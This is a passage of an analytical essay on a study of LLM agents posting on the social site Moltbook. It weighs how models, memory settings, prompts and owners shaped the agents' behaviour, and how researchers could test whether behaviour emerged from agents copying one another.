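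Even without such instructions, how much agents wrote and where they posted varied by model. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about twice as much as GPT 5.4. Sonnet and GPT posted only in m/general, while Opus posted in five submolts and Qwen 3.6 Plus in six. If many owners switched to a new model in the same week, the site's average style could change without any agent copying another.

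The rules and memory settings had smaller and less regular effects. In a two-by-two design, agents had either full or limited freedom to act and either kept or lost their notes. Ghost, with limited freedom and no notes, used eleven submolts, more than any other agent. Wilson and colleagues suggest that having no memory kept it from settling into one community, but Drifter also had no notes and used only five. Agents without notes also still had some memory, because OpenClaw kept one continuous session for each agent, and earlier visits could remain in the agent's context.

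Each setting had only one agent, so the differences between settings may partly reflect ordinary variation between agents. A second copy of Ghost, for example, might have used four submolts. The prompts that started each session also differed. The default agent and those with personalities had to engage "per your SOUL.md personality", while the agents with different models only had to engage with the platform. Comparisons between the default agent and the agents with different models therefore mix the effects of the model and the prompt.

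The experiment did not test whether agents responded to votes. Agents used a checklist that fetched the 25 newest posts, so votes did not affect which posts they read first. The checklist also included an instruction to upvote everything they found interesting, but Wilson and colleagues do not report how often the agents upvoted. Repeating the experiment with several agents per setting, and with the feed sorted by score for half of them, would test emergence much more directly.

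### The room left for emergence

*Form Without Function* calls a behaviour instruction-driven if it changed after an edit to the instructions, and model-driven if it persisted through all six edits, as the agents' flattering tone and uniform vocabulary did. The scheme has no category for emergent behaviour, and persistence doesn't show that a behaviour comes from the model. None of the edits was about tone or vocabulary, so both would also have persisted if the agents had learned them from one another or if their owners had set them.

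The first label has a similar weakness, because a behaviour can begin with an instruction and then spread by copying, as the sign-off "~fin" did in the earlier example. To check for this, the operator would have to remove the instruction and see whether the behaviour continued among agents that had never read it.

Written instructions and human owners account for many of the most visible patterns. The site's examples favoured m/general, its skill file supplied the phrase "my human", outside developers wrote the minting format, and owners could set their agents' personas. The cause is less clear for Crustafarianism. A person may have founded it, but agents may still have picked up its vocabulary from one another.

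The best candidates for emergence are small features that no file specifies, such as a title format, an abbreviation or a running joke. Researchers can look for a candidate in the archived copies of Moltbook's files, then check whether it spread while those files were unchanged and among agents with different owners and models. The archive has only 12 copies of heartbeat.md for the whole period, so researchers could miss a brief change. The owners' files are a bigger obstacle because most are private. If even a few hundred owners shared their agents' persona files and saved notes, researchers could distinguish phrases that owners supplied from those that agents picked up on the site.
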